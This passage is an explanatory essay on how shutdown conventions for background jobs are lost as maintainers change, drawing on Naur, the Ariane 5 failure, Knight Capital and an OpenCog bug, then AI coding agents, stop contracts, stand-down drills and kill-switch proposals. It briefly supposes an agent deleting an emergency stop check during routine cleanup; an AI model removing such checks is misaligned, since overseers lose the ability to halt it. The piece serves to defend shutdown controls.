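TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of how businesses would keep operating if the government ordered a model they depend on to be shut off. People also disagree about who should give the order. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, as wanting the companies that own the models to control the switch. Those companies know their systems best, but they also lose revenue when a system stops.

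As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new session begins on 3 January. Otherwise, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

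## How do shutdown conventions get lost when developers change?

When a company adopts a rule for delaying a shutdown, its programmers have to build it into software that other people will later change. A shutdown convention is a rule developers rely on for stopping a system, whether or not it is written down or the software enforces it. In Clojure, for example, the convention was to call a certain function just before the program ended, and people who had never heard of it wrote programs that would not exit.

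Shutdown conventions are easy to break because people rarely use them. A developer who breaks the stop button may not find out until somebody presses it, perhaps years later, whereas customers would complain the same day if the code that charges them broke.

Shutdown can also depend on code that seems unrelated to it. Job C, the memory loop, reaches a safe point every 30 seconds because it merges only a few notes at a time. Suppose a new developer makes it merge larger batches to save money, and each batch takes five minutes. The loop still checks for a stop order after every batch, but a controller that allows two minutes for a shutdown will now kill it partway through a batch about 60% of the time. Only a test that stops the loop would reveal the problem.

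### What programmers know that documents leave out

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called a theory. Someone who has this theory can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change it when needs change. Naur held that the program's text and documentation cannot fully convey this theory.

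His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group had to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. The second group had the annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, it made several major proposals that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without their help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

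Naur also describes a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage, and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Programmers at the sites that used it had documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. A job that runs indefinitely could be in this state for years, and an emergency stop could be the first unusual operation anyone tries on it.

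Naur's evidence comes from cases he saw himself or heard about from people involved, so it shows how knowledge can disappear but not how often. His claim that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone is stronger than two cases can support. A shutdown convention is much smaller than the theory of a whole program and may fit in one sentence. But the compiler's second group had the relevant facts in writing and didn't recognise where they applied. A developer who has read that the memory loop must stop within 30 seconds could similarly fail to connect this with the size of a batch.

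### A job that outlived its purpose

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the failure to a background job that the rocket did not need.

The job was part of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, the system works out which way is down and which way is north. This alignment assumes the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off.

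On the earlier Ariane 4, engineers let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the system switched to flight mode, because a late hold could still interrupt the launch. The switch came nine seconds before the end of the countdown. The 50 seconds gave the ground equipment time to take back control, so the crew could restart the countdown without repeating the normal alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989.

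Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need alignment to continue after flight mode began. Its developers kept the feature so that the two rockets would share software. Lions writes that they presumably thought it unwise to change something that worked well. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before zero, so alignment was due to run until 47 seconds after zero, about 40 seconds into the flight.

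The new rocket built up horizontal speed five times as fast as the old one. At 36.7 seconds, a value related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit integer in which the program tried to store it. The job would have ended by itself about ten seconds later.

A second rule about stopping then made the error fatal. The reference system's software had to shut down its own processor if it met an unexpected error. This works for a random hardware fault, because an identical backup can take over. But the backup was running the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart. Lions concludes that the units could have continued to supply their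 best estimates, so the reference system should have kept running after the error, although its alignment function should have stopped at lift-off.

Ariane 5 kept the 50-second rule from Ariane 4, but the conditions that had made it safe no longer held. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a wide safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4 for the value that failed. The inquiry found no justification for this choice in the source code, and the volume of other documents had hidden the reasoning from outside reviewers.

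Tests could have exposed the mistake, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The engineers had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but decided in 1992 to use software substitutes instead. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and the real flight path reproduced the failure.

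The Ariane 5 accident is better evidence that a stopping rule can outlast the reason for it, even in a well-documented project, than that people took the knowledge with them when they left. The Lions report does not attribute the accident to staff turnover. According to the report, several organisations took the key decisions jointly, and it praises the programme's documentation.

### A finite job that lost its ending

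In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when an old routine started by accident and could not detect that its work was complete, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router filled large "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges. One of its routines, Power Peg, stopped sending child orders when a counter of shares already traded showed that the parent order was complete.

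| Date | What Knight did | Effect on Power Peg |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left it on the servers | It could still start, and the counter could still end it |
| 2005 | Moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, without retesting Power Peg | It could start but not end |
| July 2012 | Reused the setting that had once started Power Peg for a new trading programme | An ordinary order could start it on any server that still had the old code |
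| From 27 July 2012 | Installed the new code on seven of eight servers | The eighth server was ready to run it |
| 1 August 2012 | Opened for trading under the new programme | It ran for about 45 minutes |

After the 2005 change, a job that had been finite could run indefinitely. Knight was reusing the counter in another application, and whoever moved it may have had no reason to think about a routine the company had stopped using two years earlier.

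From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders, and the router sent millions of child orders that resulted in 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute that the router sent these orders.

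Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not block orders and did not display the limits that the positions were exceeding. No automatic control enforced the $2 million limit on one account, although Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market.

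In one attempted repair, the team made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left those servers with the old code, and incoming orders started Power Peg there too. Undoing a recent change is usually a reasonable response to a sudden fault, but here it was safe only if the old code could still stop, as it could in 2003. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

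The SEC also concluded that a written requirement to retest Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. Although made in hindsight, this judgement is convincing because the fault did not depend on timing, and a single test that filled one order completely would have shown that the routine kept going. Like the Ariane report, the SEC doesn't identify staff turnover as a cause. An employee who worked with Power Peg in 2003 and stayed until 2012 could have been just as confident that it stopped by itself.

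### A stop command that hung

The archives of OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, contain a smaller example. OpenCog's server program ran background tasks called mind-agents and had a command named agents-stop. According to the bug report *Deadlock when destroying agents in example SingleAgentModule*, using this command with one of the project's example modules makes the program hang. The code that destroys the agents takes a lock and then calls other code that waits for the same lock, which never becomes free. The bug tracker lists the report as new and unassigned.

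In *CogServer replacement?*, Treutlein (2017) asked the project's mailing list what could replace the server. Another developer, Linas Vepstas, replied that the code for managing mind-agents was "completely buggy" and had become mixed up with the server through "historical accident". The discussion does not mention how to stop the agents, but this is weak evidence that anyone had forgotten, since the question was about the server's design. The bug report supports only the narrower point that sample code, which other developers might copy, contained a stop that did not work.

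### When AI agents maintain the code

Naur assumed that a team might maintain a program for years. If an AI agent maintains the code, the "team" can change with every session, because a new session normally starts without the previous one's working context. It has to rely on the files, so any understanding of the program that the agent did not write down is lost.

Knowledge can also disappear within a session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the earlier part with a summary. Suppose an operator tells an agent never to repeat job B, the database migration, without first checking whether an earlier attempt committed. Hours later, a summary might keep the migration's progress but omit the warning because the agent had not yet needed it. Rules about stopping are especially at risk if the summary favours information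 used in recent work.

Developers can avoid losing shutdown conventions by putting them in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, but the file can become out of date. A file that described Ctrl+C as the way to stop everything in Codex would have become wrong in March 2026, when the shortcut stopped closing background terminals. An outdated file can be more dangerous than no instructions because its wrong instructions look reliable.

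Routine maintenance can also remove a shutdown check. An agent told to remove unused code might find a check for stop orders that has never run outside an emergency, delete it and see every test pass. The same agent might have deleted Power Peg in 2003, which would have saved Knight a great deal of money. Such an agent could help or harm, depending on whether a test covers the stop check.

AI maintainers may also have advantages over Naur's second group. They can reread all the documentation before every change, if it fits in the context window, and run a long set of tests after each one. But the second group had trouble seeing where the documented facilities applied, and rereading helps only if the model can recognize this. These are inferences from how coding agents work, and they don't show how often an agent loses a rule about stopping.

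### Recording how each job stops

One remedy is a written stop contract for each background job. It should include the assumptions behind the rule as well as the rule itself, so that a later developer can recognise a change that affects it. For the agent with four jobs, the contracts might contain the following:

| Job | How to stop it | What has to remain true | A change that would break the rule |
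|---|---|---|---|
| A, the test run | Abort it at once | The tests alter only their own copy of the data | Someone adds a test that writes to the live database |
| B, the database migration | Allow up to two minutes for the commit, then kill it | The whole change takes effect in one commit | Someone splits it into several commits |
| C, the memory loop | Halt it at the next safe point | A pass takes no more than 30 seconds | Someone makes the batches larger |
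| D, the nightly update | Disable the schedule, then stop the sub-agent | Only one schedule can start it | Someone adds a second schedule in the cloud |

The third column holds the kind of information missing on Ariane 5. Lions recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software and giving the documents that justify code the same attention as the code. He also wanted each piece of equipment to have an explicit list of restrictions on its use, which would have shown that the reference system was unsuitable for Ariane 5's flight path.

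Documents also need maintenance. Knight was legally required to keep a written description of its risk controls, but its first attempts were incomplete and partly inaccurate, and staff had to spend considerable time correcting them before they could assess any of the controls. A stop contract is more likely to stay accurate if the software reads its time limits from the contract and a test fails when the two don't match.

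### Stopping the system on purpose

A test can protect a shutdown convention even if nobody remembers the reason for it. The test has to stop a job while it is working, and should check the result from outside the harness, since the harness's own record can be wrong, as Joshi's was. A full test of job B would go as follows:

1. Start the migration on a copy of the database.
2. Send the stop order at a random moment.
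3. After the time limit, check that no process is still running and that nothing further changes.
4. Check that the database contains either the whole change or none of it.
5. Restart the machine and check that the migration stays off.

One such test is enough to find a fault like Knight's, which occurred every time. Faults that depend on timing need more tests. If a stop does damage only during a particular 3 seconds of a 90-second job, a stop at a random time has a 1 in 30 chance of exposing the fault. Thirty tests would find it about 64% of the time, and 90 tests about 95% of the time. Each test would run for an average of 45 seconds, so 90 tests would take a little over an hour in sequence, or a few minutes in parallel. Developers can also aim some of the stops at moments that look risky, such as just before a commit.

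Tests cover only the conditions that someone thinks to include. Ariane's reference system passed demanding tests of its physical environment, but none used the new rocket's flight path. Developers should therefore rerun the tests whenever a job moves to a new setting, even if its code has not changed.

The same discipline should apply to retired jobs. As long as old code can start, its ability to stop needs testing, and deleting the code is usually less work. Deletion can break other software that has come to depend on part of the old code, as another application at Knight did with the counter. But the dependent software then fails its own tests, which reveals a dependency that would stay hidden if the old code were left in place.

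### Owners and expiry dates

A register can help a company deal with background jobs that nobody remembers. Each entry would list the job's owner, its purpose and the date the job expires unless the owner confirms that the company still needs it. If the developer who set up a job leaves, the entry passes to someone else, who has to find out what the job does before renewing it.

Whether a job is kept or stopped by default matters more than the date of its review. Ariane's developers could have dropped the alignment feature when they adapted the software, but they kept it because it had caused no trouble. An owner who gets an automatic reminder about a quiet job could easily keep it for the same reason. After the accident, Lions recommended the opposite default, that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". Under that rule, an owner who wants to keep a job has to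 give a current reason beyond the fact that it still works.

What happens when an entry expires should depend on the job. The memory loop can stop, but if a safety monitor's entry expires, the register should alert several people and start a handover before the monitor stops. Otherwise, the company could lose its monitoring because someone was on holiday.

The register will also have gaps if it depends on people to fill it in. Knight left one trading desk out of its description of its systems until July 2012, nearly a year after the deadline, even though that desk had lost almost $7.5 million in an accident in October 2011. It is better to regularly compare the register with what the operating system and the cloud provider list as running, and to investigate any mismatch.

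### Stand-down drills

Automated tests do not show whether people know when to use the stop, but a drill tests both that and the software. At Knight, the technology team worked throughout the incident, but no procedure covered when to disconnect the router.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for organisations that use AI agents, especially in national security and critical infrastructure. The organisation orders an agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The agent should get no access to real systems until the organisation is sure that it will obey. The proposal also calls for drills with teams of agents, because tests of single agents can miss what agents do together, and cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example.

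Passing such a drill before deployment doesn't show that the software will still stop after its next update, so the organisation has to repeat the drill. If a stop mechanism is equally likely to break at any time, quarterly drills would leave a fault in place for about six weeks on average and yearly drills for about six months, compared with the seven years that Power Peg's missing counter went unnoticed.

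Drills can also do harm. Knight lost $7.5 million in October 2011 after a weekend disaster-recovery test. When trading began on Monday, one desk's software was still using the test data to generate prices. Knight added a check of the data to its recovery checklist, but did not ask more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders. A stand-down drill should end with a check that every system has returned to normal, and the first few drills should be run on a copy of the system or during a quiet period.

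### California's proposal for verified shutdowns

California may require AI developers to have outsiders check their stop controls repeatedly. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to gather expert recommendations on AI safety. The proposals under consideration included a "kill switch" for the most capable ("frontier") models. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. The order did not require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

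The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations, published in November, that would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every such order, identify lessons and update its guidance. Updating the guidance could preserve knowledge about stopping AI systems after the engineers and officials involved have moved on.

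Repeated verification addresses the fault that Knight missed, if the verifier actually stops the system. Knight reviewed its controls periodically, and its chief executive signed an annual certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error he did not notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. In its reviews, Knight had largely checked that existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Lions similarly wanted reviewers to examine the substance of an argument instead of confirming that someone had carried out a check.

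Verifiers also need to be independent of the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel suggested that the state could license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

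The proposals concern large developers and their models. A business that uses one of those models to run four background jobs would still have to test its own schedules, sub-agents and database.

None of this is binding yet, and California has no power to order such a shutdown. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office.
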